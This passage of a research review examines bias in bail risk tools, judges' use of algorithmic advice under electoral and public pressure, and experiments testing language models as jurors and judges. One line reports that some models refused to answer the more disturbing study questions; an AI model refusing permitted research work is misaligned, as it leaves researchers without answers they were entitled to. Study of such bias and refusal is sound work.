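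Like the human jurors, the models were harsher on White defendants, whose odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times those of Black defendants, and much harsher when there were five accusers, which made the odds about 18 times higher. The models also convicted more often after a short delay and when the defendant was a dentist, but neither detail had a robust effect on people. NYU Shanghai's summary of the study, *Large Language Models as Jurors*, presents the delay effect as a copy of human bias, which does not fit the human results.

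The models also put the probability of guilt slightly higher than the human jurors did, at about 64 percent on average compared with 59 percent, but they voted guilty only 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent. They apparently applied a higher standard of proof. Their probability ratings varied much less than people's, but that consistency doesn't help a defendant if the ratings share a bias.

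*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five newer models for two biases that could matter when the public is angry. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. The halo effect is the tendency to let an impressive trait of a person or company, such as prestige, influence unrelated judgments. Liu changed the names and details of earlier human experiments so that the models could not repeat published results.

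| What changed in the case | Difference among people | Difference among the models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate broke a student's iPad (student's moral rating, 9-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.5 to +1.9 |
| A sexual assault victim had consented at first (victim's moral rating) | −0.9 | 0 |
| The employer in a discrimination case was prestigious (compensation) | 3 times as much | 1.6 to 3 times as much |
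| The defendant in a theft case was a doctor instead of a receptionist (sentence) | +8 months | −3 to +13 months |
| An expert witness came from a less prestigious university (likelihood of a death sentence, 10-point scale) | +1.5 | +0.1 to +0.6 |

The models all gave answers at least as sympathetic to the owner of the broken iPad as people's were, and most gave more sympathetic ones. They did not penalize the victim who had at first consented, but only two models answered both versions of that case, and both gave the highest possible rating each time. The employer's prestige made a difference, though usually a smaller one than among people, and the expert's university made very little.

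These comparisons are rough. Liu took the human figures from several different studies and averaged only ten valid answers per version from each model, so a few months' difference in a sentence could easily be chance. Some models refused to answer the more disturbing questions. The models' dollar awards also varied widely, much like those of the mock juries in the punitive damages experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

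The largest of these experiments used real Chinese criminal cases. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 court documents and made 177,100 versions by changing details such as the defendant's sex or the type of court. They tested 16 models, 15 of them at the setting that minimizes randomness, and 14 of those 15 had more biases than chance could explain.

Many of these biases matched earlier findings about human courts. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally got shorter sentences. Where household registration mattered, defendants registered in rural areas tended to get longer sentences, as they do in Chinese courts. The defendant's wealth also affected many models. The victim's age, which has influenced human decisions in some studies, had a significant effect in only one model.

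The models' predicted sentences were off by about 65 months on average, and the average error was 219 percent of the real sentence. A prediction that is too short can be off by at most 100 percent, so many of the predicted sentences must have been far too long. Hu and colleagues tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and the larger systems now available may be more accurate. But the newer and larger models in their sample were not significantly less biased.

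### Why a resemblance does not prove the cause

Some of the evidence fits the idea that these models learned their biases from biased courts or angry news coverage. Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentencing was closer to that of real judges also had more biases, as we would expect if the models had learned courts' actual practices, including the unfair ones.

But a more accurate model could look more biased just because its answers are less random. Models with more random answers had fewer detectable biases, because randomness can hide a small but steady difference. The models also responded to the parties' sexual orientation, which Chinese judgments rarely mention. They probably did not learn that from court records alone, though they could have learned it from other text.

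A person and a model can also reach the same conclusion by similar reasoning. Five independent accusations may seem like stronger evidence than one to anyone who thinks about the case, even someone who hasn't read about similar trials. Courts often restrict this kind of evidence because it can prejudice a jury. The models' reaction is therefore a problem, but it may not have come from public outrage.

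Developers also train language models further after they have learned from text, partly to make their answers less biased or offensive. This later training could remove a human bias, reverse it or add a new one. It might be why Liu's models did not penalize the victim who had at first consented, but her experiment can't separate the effects of later training from those of earlier training.

Sun and colleagues looked for causes by asking the models questions before the verdict, such as whether the defendant was a typical sex offender. The answers partly accounted for the harsher treatment of White defendants. However, they came from the same models as the verdicts, so they show only that the two outputs are correlated, not what caused either. Sun and colleagues' suggestion that news about powerful offenders biased the models against the dentist is also a guess. When o1 compared two transcripts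 side by side, it consistently rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty, the opposite of the pattern when the models read one transcript at a time.

One result suggests that attitudes from public debate do not always affect a model's decisions. The #MeToo movement made people more aware of why victims delay reporting an assault. The models' responses showed strong agreement that reporting had become easier, but this made no difference to how the models treated a long delay.

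A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, but leave coverage of a particular scandal out of one copy's training. If the two copies then sentenced similar cases differently, the coverage would be the cause. None of these three studies did this. None of them varied public anger either, though other researchers have done so by showing models public opinion while they decide.

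### Who sets the threshold

Public pressure can also change a system's advice without changing what the system learned, because someone has to choose the threshold that turns a score into a recommendation, as in Kentucky. Albright (2025) stresses in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that this choice is a value judgment.

MDRC's *Pretrial Justice Reform Study* describes the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that calculates risk scores from nine facts about a defendant's history. Each jurisdiction uses its own framework to turn the scores into recommendations, so defendants with the same scores can get different recommendations in different places. Koepke and Robinson argue that these frameworks contain important moral choices but get little public debate. The officials who write them may still worry about how voters will react if a released defendant commits a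 murder.

A tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used since 2012 to advise officers on whether to detain immigrants, the Risk Classification Assessment, shows how much such a choice can matter. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained its scoring rules after a long legal fight. ICE supervisors had often overridden the tool, so the agency changed it to agree with them more. The agency altered the points for some offenses and moved the thresholds, so that some characteristics previously rated as low danger became moderate. It also let the tool recommend release or bond in fewer situations.

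The agency had changed the tool to fit what officials were already doing, so a low override rate is weak evidence that they trusted it. Supervisors' past preference for detention became part of the risk assessment, and later officers would see that preference as a measure of risk.

ICE removed the tool's option to recommend bond in 2015, according to The Intercept (2020), and its option to recommend release on June 5, 2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. It referred cases two-thirds less often than before and recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

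*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after the software change. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Officers were only slightly more likely than before to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to reverse them when they did. The drop was abrupt and came on the day of the change, which is good evidence that the new version caused it.

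The evidence is less clear about which part of the new version mattered. ICE changed both the risk scores and the recommendations, so, as Albright points out, we can't separate their effects. ICE officers also answer to supervisors, so they may follow a tool more closely than an independent judge would.

The role of public pressure is uncertain too. President Trump had campaigned for stricter immigration enforcement, and the 2017 change came a few months after he took office, so the election is a plausible cause. But ICE had also been making the tool harsher under the previous administration. Hausman's study shows that officials can carry out a policy through software, but it doesn't show that voters or the news made them do it.

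### When a released defendant commits a crime

A crime by someone a court has just released is an obvious reason to change a bail tool. New Jersey has the clearest record of such changes, though pressure there built up from many cases. In January 2017, the state replaced money bail with a system that uses the Public Safety Assessment. In *State of New Jersey vs. C.W*, an appeals court described one early revision. The advice for the most serious cases had been to detain the defendant or release them under strict conditions, and in March the courts changed it to a plain recommendation against release.

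The next month, in *AG letter asking for bail reform changes* (2017), Elie Honig of the state attorney general's office asked for bigger changes. He wanted certain gun charges to trigger a recommendation against release regardless of the defendant's score. He passed on complaints from police and prosecutors and described eight cases. In the three gun cases, prosecutors had not asked for detention, which Honig said the low scores and recommendations to release had made difficult to get.

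While the courts considered this request, the attorney general changed the rules for police and prosecutors. *Attorney General Strengthens Bail Reform Directive* (New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, 2017) reports that the score at which they would normally seek an arrest warrant fell from 4 to 3 out of 6 on either risk scale. For serious crimes, the score at which prosecutors would normally seek detention fell from 5 to 4. A defendant with a score of 4 was no more dangerous than before but was now more likely to face a detention request.

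Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias* reports that a mother sued the foundation behind the assessment that July, after a man whom a court had released a few days earlier allegedly shot her son. The courts later made their recommendations in gun cases stricter, but the direct cause was a new law. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, announced that the courts had revised the framework after the legislature changed the rules for gun offenses. By November 2024, certain weapons charges moved the recommendation one step towards detention, according to the New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). If the framework would otherwise have recommended release with the strictest monitoring, such a charge meant that it recommended against release.

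In North Carolina, a single crime had a more direct effect, though it changed the rules around the tool and not the tool itself. On August 22, 2025, an attacker fatally stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee, on Charlotte's light rail. The state responded with Iryna's Law, which made pretrial release harder and required judges to see every defendant's criminal history first (WFAE, 2025). Judges who release a defendant must also explain the decision in writing, according to WSOC-TV. Charlotte's county kept the Public Safety Assessment and expected to use it more often because of the law.

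A 2017 murder in San Francisco raised similar questions about a bail tool because one of the suspects was already on probation for a felony (KPBS, 2017). But none of these cases shows officials dropping a tool or rewriting its scores because of one publicized crime. In North Carolina, however, the same score can now lead to a stricter decision because the law around it has changed. Checking whether the score still predicts rearrest would not detect that change.

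## Judges who receive algorithmic advice while the public is watching

Judges can follow algorithmic advice more closely at some times than at others, even when the risk score, its threshold and the relevant law stay the same. Bail is a good place to study this because judges decide within minutes, often with a recommendation in front of them, and a released defendant who commits a crime can end up in a campaign advertisement.

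### Closer agreement before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, asked whether judges make better use of a risk algorithm when voters are watching. They compared 17 bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections in 2017 with 38 who did not. Between November 2016 and July 2019, the judges heard 38,953 cases, all with the algorithm's advice.

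Just before the election, the 17 judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the election. Pretrial misconduct (missing court or being rearrested before trial) changed little.

The two groups of judges saw very similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues show that the algorithm recommended detention in 20 percent of each group's cases, and that the average defendant in both groups had just under ten prior arrests. A local event that autumn, such as a wave of robberies, should have influenced all 55 judges, so comparing the groups largely removes its effect. The judges' own elections are therefore the most likely explanation, though 17 judges in one election year is a small sample.

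Judges' greater agreement with the algorithm before an election is a publicity effect, because the defendants and their scores had not changed, only how close the vote was. Over the whole period, judges released 67 percent of the people whom the algorithm advised detaining. If that share fell to a hypothetical 60 percent before an election, seven more of every 100 such defendants would be in jail than at other times. A court administrator who tracked only how often judges followed advice to detain would see agreement rise from 33 to 40 percent, and might report this as progress because the algorithm had been tested.

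Judges normally overrode most recommendations to detain, so they could become much harsher just by overriding fewer of them. A judge who wanted to look tough could do so by following the official advice.

If the judges had been using the algorithm to catch dangerous people they would otherwise have missed, misconduct should have fallen, but the study detected no fall. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny, at least through partisan elections, will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. The misconduct result is weaker evidence than the detention result because high-risk defendants are only a fifth of the cases. If judges detained an extra 10 percent of them, and 30 percent of those people would have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

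A bigger limitation is that the 38 comparison judges had the algorithm too. The study can show that judges with a decision aid still respond to elections, but not whether the aid makes them more or less responsive. In the invented example, detention of high-risk defendants rises by 7 percentage points before the vote. The algorithm dampens the effect if detention would have risen by 12 points without it, and amplifies the effect if detention would have risen by only 2. To tell which, the study would need a third group of judges who faced the same election without algorithmic advice. The sentencing cycles in Washington and North Carolina can't serve as that group, because they concern prison terms in other places and years.

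### Scoring a judge when detained defendants leave no record

Whether closer agreement with an algorithm is good or bad depends partly on what judges add when they disagree with it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges usually decide before the hearing starts, based on a written report. The report contains a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It also contains details that the algorithm ignores, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant has a phone number.

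Comparing these judges with the algorithm is hard because only released defendants can miss court or get arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15 percent. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 10 whom the judge detained. Nobody knows what those 10 would have done. The algorithm looks excellent if we assume they would all have behaved well, and terrible if we assume they would all have committed misconduct. When Angelova and colleagues applied both assumptions to the real data, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

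Their solution relies on the court's schedule, which makes it close to random which judge a defendant sees on a given shift. The judges therefore get similar defendants, but some release about 70 percent of them and others more than 95 percent. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be an estimate of the rate for the whole group. No judge released everyone, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extended a line through the points to 100 percent. They estimated that 14.7 percent of defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everybody.

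They then repeated the exercise for only those defendants whose risk scores fell below a cutoff, using a range of cutoffs. This gave an estimate of how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm released 70, 80 or 90 percent of defendants, starting with the safest. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge ranks defendants as the algorithm does and overrides its advice only because she prefers to release more people, her misconduct rate will match the algorithm's, and it will be higher only if she chooses the wrong people to release.

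By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, with a margin of error of around 28 points. The misconduct rate among the defendants judges released was 15.9 percent, higher than the 14.7 percent estimated for releasing everybody.

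These estimates depend on extending the line correctly. In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that point. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse. Judges might also appear to do worse because they accept more missed court dates to prevent violence. But when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse.

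The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, and they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did. Both groups also responded similarly to the facts the algorithm uses, but they differed in how they handled everything else. For example, the weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no phone number or lived out of state, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. Former police officers were less likely than other judges to be in the stronger group, but experience and political party made no clear difference.

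### After an unrelated violent crime

Vivid but useless information can also come from another case. Angelova and colleagues studied what happened after a judge handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge was generally not the one who had released that person, and the defendants who came before the judge next had nothing to do with the crime.

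Over the following four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points. The drop was largest in the second shift and had disappeared by the fourth. Misconduct among released defendants fell by only 0.1 points, so the judges do not seem to have learned anything that helped them identify risky people, although the misconduct estimate is very rough.

| Defendants or judges | Change in release rate (percentage points) | Margin of error |
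|---|---|---|
| All cases | −5.4 | ±3.4 |
| Weaker judges | −5.6 | ±4.4 |
| Stronger judges | +0.2 | ±4.4 |
| White defendants | −0.7 | ±4.8 |
| Non-white defendants | −10.0 | ±4.6 |
| Not on probation or parole | −3.6 | ±2.4 |
| On probation or parole | −9.4 | ±7.6 |

The 5.8-point gap between weaker and stronger judges is uncertain, because its margin of error is about 6 points. The racial gap is clearer. Non-white defendants accounted for nearly all of the extra detention, which the researchers attribute to judges' mental picture of who commits violent crimes.

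This reaction resembles the one that Philippe and Ouss found among French jurors after crime stories on the evening news, except that the judges encountered the crime in their own courtroom rather than on television. Angelova and colleagues explain it similarly, by saying that a recent and shocking case comes too easily to mind. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit Albright's suggestion that such a crime may make the public more critical of lenient judges, so that releasing anyone becomes a bigger risk to the judge's reputation.

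Judges who had the algorithm's advice still detained more defendants after a violent crime. The extra detention fell mainly on defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and judges overrode that advice 5.2 percentage points more often. Before an election, judges also detained more people, but they did so while departing from the algorithm less. How often judges agree with an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of whether it protects their decisions from outside pressure.

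### Kentucky's advice to be lenient

Algorithmic advice can also counter public pressure, as it did in Kentucky. A 2011 state law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which covered about 90 percent of cases. Before the law, judges had been setting bail without money in only 32 percent. Judges heard about each case from a court officer over the phone, and under the law they could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk."

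Albright compared about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who got lenient bail, meaning they did not have to post money, rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, she compared cases on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14. Even before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to give lenient bail just below the line, partly because "moderate" sounds safer than "high." After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40 percent of the lenient bail rate just above the line, which was 16 percent.

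The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably ignored before. Albright estimated how often judges had already used it from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. They appear to have used it in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the recommendation's effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient bail in these marginal cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges could see without a label that they were low risk.

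Albright set up two rival models to explain why a recommendation might matter. In the first, it only gives judges information about the defendant. Since Kentucky's judges could already get the risk level, the new recommendation should have changed nothing. In the second, it also changes what a mistake costs the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature had advised release, and some of the blame goes elsewhere. The judge in both models requires money bail when

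chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

where both costs are costs to the judge. Suppose a defendant has a 15 percent chance of misconduct, and the judge expects 8 units of blame if it happens. The left side is 1.2. Money bail would keep this defendant in jail half the time, and the judge puts the cost of jailing him at 2 units, so the right side is 1.0 and she requires the money. If a recommendation to be lenient cuts the blame to 4 units, the left side falls to 0.6 and she lets him go home without paying. Nothing about the defendant has changed.

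The second model predicts more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones, which is roughly what happened. But this result is stronger evidence against the first model than for the second. Albright did not measure blame, and judges may have followed the recommendation for reasons unrelated to it. They may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for departing from it.

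Her evidence on that point is anecdotal. Judges in New York City reportedly often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, and part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the risk assessment. These stories show that public figures talk about algorithms and rules when they assign or avoid blame, but not how often judges think about blame when they set bail.

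Kentucky's judges increased their use of lenient bail from 31 to about 46 percent, but they still required money or ordered detention in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it. The American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organization, reported that release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

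Judges elsewhere also vary widely in how often they follow algorithmic advice. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 percent of judges followed advice to release less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. The judges who followed it most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, with no difference in reoffending. The area a judge represents helped predict how often they followed the advice, which may reflect the influence of local voters, but their age and previous job also helped predict it.

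The Kentucky study found that bail became more lenient on average, but it did not test whether judges with a recommendation react less to an election or a notorious crime. The model predicts that they will react less if recommendations reduce the blame they expect, but Albright did not observe this.

### Whether the public blames a judge less for following an algorithm

If judges follow advice in order to avoid blame, it matters whether the public blames them less when they do. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this with survey experiments. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both had recommended either probation or prison. Participants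 rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

The first experiment combined two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants' blame of the judge was higher by about 9 percent of the scale when the judge had agreed with an algorithm that recommended probation than when the judge had decided alone. It was about 6 percent higher when the judge had rejected an algorithm that recommended prison. Participants also blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but this did not reduce their blame of the judge. The effect of advice from the probation officer did not differ significantly from that of advice from the algorithm.

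These effects are small, and participants were no less likely to say they would vote for the judge. In a second experiment with new participants, the differences in blame were too small to distinguish from chance. The extra blame in the first experiment may therefore not be real, and the safest reading is that an algorithm's advice makes little difference to how much the public blames a judge.

The second experiment also suggested why agreeing with the algorithm doesn't protect a judge from blame. Some participants seemed to think that a judge who followed the algorithm had given up the job of judging, and they blamed the judge more as a result. People who trusted experts were harsher on a judge who rejected the advice, while people who distrusted experts were more lenient, so an average across the public can hide both reactions.

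Albright's explanation could still be right despite this, because judges act on the blame they expect, and they may be wrong about how the public would react. The mistake could last a long time, because released defendants rarely commit crimes shocking enough to make the news, and a judge who followed the advice never finds out how much angrier people would have been if she had ignored it.

Judges may also have a different audience in mind from the survey participants. The participants read one neutral paragraph, while a voter may hear about a case only from an opponent's advertisement, which can easily accuse the judge of ignoring the risk assessment. Prosecutors, senior judges and reporters can also damage a judge's career, and they may care more about procedure than the average voter does. The study included no advertisements or news coverage, so it could not test what happens when someone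 is trying to make the judge look bad.

Who gave the advice could also matter. Ozer and colleagues described an algorithm designed by computer scientists and criminal justice experts, whereas Kentucky's recommendation was in a state law. Voters might more readily accept a judge's explanation that he followed the legislature than that he followed a computer. The survey also described a repeat offender who killed someone, while most of Kentucky's recommendations concerned people with few risk factors.

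Kentucky's results may also have had nothing to do with blame, and judges may have been following instructions or saving effort. The survey makes that explanation somewhat more plausible, but Angelova and colleagues' election study suggests that blame matters. Judges who merely found it easier to follow advice would have no reason to become more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before an election. The simplest account that fits all three studies is that judges expect following an algorithm to protect them from blame, and probably overestimate how much it will.

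### What judges say they do with risk scores

Interviews provide the most direct evidence of what judges expect. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. Judges in one county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that could put them in the next day's edition. Another judge described the "worst nightmare" of releasing someone who then hurts a person, and said that any of the judges could have been the one in such news stories.

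Some judges openly used the scores to protect themselves from criticism. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, said he sometimes cited a good score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. The algorithm may have helped him resist pressure by giving him an official reason to do what he already thought was right.

Judges in the same courts also set scores aside easily. In 50 hours of observation in one county, Esthappan often heard judges open hearings by declaring that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they would say "despite" the score and then give a brief moral judgment of the case. One judge interrupted a public defender who was arguing from a low score and ordered detention because the defendant had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The judge may have been right about the danger, since the score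 did not account for the weapon. But the example shows that a low score does little to restrain a judge who has strong feelings about a particular crime.

Esthappan concludes that judges cited scores when doing so helped them politically and ignored the scores when it didn't. He also points out that judges suffer politically if they release someone against the advice and that person is arrested again, but not if they are harsher than the advice. That fits the patterns before elections and after violent crimes. Interviews can't measure how common the behavior is, though, and judges may be reluctant to admit that they think about voters. Only two of the four counties had judges who stood for re-election.

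Other judges ignore the advice altogether. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges and several other officials in Pennsylvania about a risk assessment that the state introduced for sentencing in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and called it "useless" and "a non-thing." Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but the state sentencing commission's initial analysis also found that the tool had no impact on sentences.

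The risk assessment tool that the judges ignored gave them very little information. It calculates a score from 0 to 18, but the judge sees only the words "Additional Information" if the defendant is at low or high risk, or "NA" if the risk is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to learn more about the defendant, usually by ordering a background report. Some counties already ordered these reports routinely, and many judges had heard little about how the tool worked. Pruss does not think the judges ignored it because they distrusted algorithms, since even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this tool.

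Public pressure helped make the tool this weak. Between 2017 and 2019, the sentencing commission received more than 100 public statements about it, most of them very negative, and many critics warned that it would worsen racial bias. The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts one at a time, including a display that showed judges how a defendant's score compared with other people's. The critics' concerns may have been justified, but the tool that survived recommends no sentence. A judge who fears an election therefore cannot use it to justify being lenient or harsh, and there is no reason to expect it to change the electoral cycle that Huber and Gordon found in the same state.

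### When advice reduces pressure and when it gives pressure an outlet

The direction of the advice probably matters more than its accuracy. Albright's model can show why if we also assume that judges are blamed more for releasing someone against advice to detain than for releasing someone when there was no advice. Her examples support this assumption, but nobody has measured it.

In an invented example, a judge is deciding whether to require money bail for two defendants. The first has a 15 percent chance of misconduct if released, and the judge puts the expected harm of requiring bail at 1.0 units. The second has a 30 percent chance, but he is the only person caring for a sick parent, so the judge puts the harm at 2.5. If a released defendant commits misconduct, the judge receives 4 units of blame in a quiet month and 8 during a campaign. Algorithmic advice to release halves that blame,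 and advice to detain raises it by half.

| Defendant and advice | Expected blame, quiet month | Expected blame, campaign | Cost of money bail | Decision, quiet month | Decision, campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, no advice | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | No money | Money bail |
| First, advice to release | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No money | No money |
| Second, no advice | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | No money | No money |
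| Second, advice to detain | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | No money | Money bail |

The same algorithm can dampen the campaign's effect for the first defendant and create an effect for the second that would not otherwise exist. The judge was willing to risk releasing the second defendant until she received official written advice against it.

The real courts fit this picture fairly well. Kentucky's law either recommended leniency or made no recommendation, so it could protect a judge who released someone but gave no official backing to one who wanted to be harsh. The algorithm in the election study sometimes recommended detention, and judges followed that advice more often before the vote.

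However, advice to release protects a judge only if she wants the protection. A judge who has just seen a violent case may sincerely believe that the next defendant is dangerous. Less blame for releasing him will not change her mind, and she is free to override the advice. In the model, her belief would appear as a higher chance of misconduct, not a higher cost of error.

Courts could make harsh overrides harder by requiring judges to explain them. Kentucky accepted an explanation of a couple of words over the phone. North Carolina's new rule on written reasons for release adds to the pressure to detain. Requiring equally detailed reasons for detaining someone against the algorithm's advice would counter that pressure, but the stronger judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have to explain their good overrides too.

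Kentucky would be a good place to test whether lenient advice protects judges from electoral pressure. Its judges face voters, and high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, could serve as the comparison group that the election study lacked. If bail became harsher before an election for high-risk defendants but stayed the same for those just below the high-risk cutoff, and no such difference existed before 2011, the recommendation would probably explain the difference.

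## Language models deciding cases under public anger, sympathy and persuasion

Unlike a risk score, a language model can respond directly to public anger in the text it receives. Researchers have begun to test whether models respond to public opinion, likeable or hateful defendants, and skilled arguments in that text.

### Labor disputes and social media comments

The experiment that comes closest to testing public pressure used Chinese labor disputes. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues took 10,000 court records from 2019 to 2021, removed the judges' reasoning and rulings, and had five language models decide how much each employer should pay. They chose disputes over unpaid wages and overtime because judges have some discretion over the amounts. In the baseline run, the prompt told the model to act as a judge who decides strictly by labor law, regardless of public opinion.

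For the second run, they collected 309,642 comments from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and sorted them by topic and sentiment. The models received summary figures instead of the comments. For each case, the prompt listed five topics, such as workers' income or opinions of employers, with the number of comments, the share that were negative, and how actively users had responded. Between 74 and 86 percent of the comments on each topic were negative. The comments were about working life in general, not any of the 10,000 cases, so they are more like the crime stories that French jurors saw on television than like pretrial publicity.

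| Model | Average deviation from the real award, baseline | With opinion data | Change in the average award relative to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | +85% | +287% | +109% |
| ChatGLM-4-9b | +126% | +146% | +9% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | +40% | +48% | +6% |
| gemma-2-9b | +82% | +165% | +46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +52% | +78% | +18% |

All five models awarded more than the courts had, even in the baseline run, and adding the opinion data raised their awards further. The size of the increase varied widely between models. DeepSeek V2.5 went from 1.40 to 1.48 times the real award, a much smaller change than the baseline differences between the models.

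The overall figures are plain averages across nine occupational groups, and the result for farui-plus, a legal model from Alibaba, depends heavily on one of them. In elementary occupations, such as cleaning and laboring, its awards went from 37 percent above the real ones to 1,568 percent above. Without that group, its average award would have risen by about 19 percent instead of 109 percent. A few cases with tiny real awards could produce such a figure, since awarding 50,000 yuan where the court awarded 1,000 is 4,900 percent too high.

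### Whether the comments amplified anything

Xie and colleagues conclude that public opinion systematically increases the models' deviation from real judgments. In 45 comparisons, covering five models and nine occupational groups, the average award moved further from the real one in 42, moved closer in two and stayed the same in one. The biggest exception was again farui-plus, whose awards to service and sales workers fell from 416 percent above the real ones to 66 percent above.

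The most alarming numbers in the study by Xie and colleagues are ratios of a model's error with the opinion data to its error without it. Suppose a court awarded 50,000 yuan. A model that awarded 50,010 without the opinion data and 60,000 with it would have a ratio of 1,000, because its error grew from 10 to 10,000. A model that went from 80,000 to 110,000 would have a ratio of only 2, although its award rose by about three times as much. One nearly perfect baseline answer can therefore dominate the average. In elementary occupations, DeepSeek V2.5's awards moved closer to the real ones on average when it saw the opinion data, from 72 percent above to 43 percent above, but Xie and colleagues treat its average ratio of 253 in that group as a sign of vulnerability.

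They also report a "compensation inflation multiple", which is the award with the opinion data divided by the real award. This only restates the deviation in a different form, since an award 287 percent above the real one is 3.87 times the real one.

A more serious problem is that the two runs differed in more than public opinion, because the opinion data "replaced the original judicial context" in the prompt. If that context included the instruction to decide strictly by labor law, removing it could have raised the awards even if the comments had no effect. Two more runs, one with both the legal instructions and the comments and one with neither, would separate the effects.

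Even a cleaner experiment of this kind could not show whether the models respond more than human judges do unless we also knew how much judges' awards change when they see the same figures. Xie and colleagues compared the models with judges' actual awards. The judges made those awards while the Chinese public was arguing about unpaid overtime, so the awards may already include some response to that debate.

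The models are also weak by the standards of 2026. Three of the five have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and DeepSeek V2.5 dates from 2024. The safest conclusion is that small or old models awarded more money (6 to 46 percent more in four of the five) after a prompt change that included public opinion.

### A war crimes appeal with two defendants

Experiments with stronger models have mostly varied the defendant rather than the public's mood. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn based one on a real appeal at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he was guilty only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Thirty-one US federal judges read the trial judgment, the agreed facts, both sides' briefs and an earlier decision by the tribunal.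 They had an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction.

Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, while others received one that supported reversal. The defendant also varied between Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, and Borislav Vuković, who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Their attitudes after the war had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

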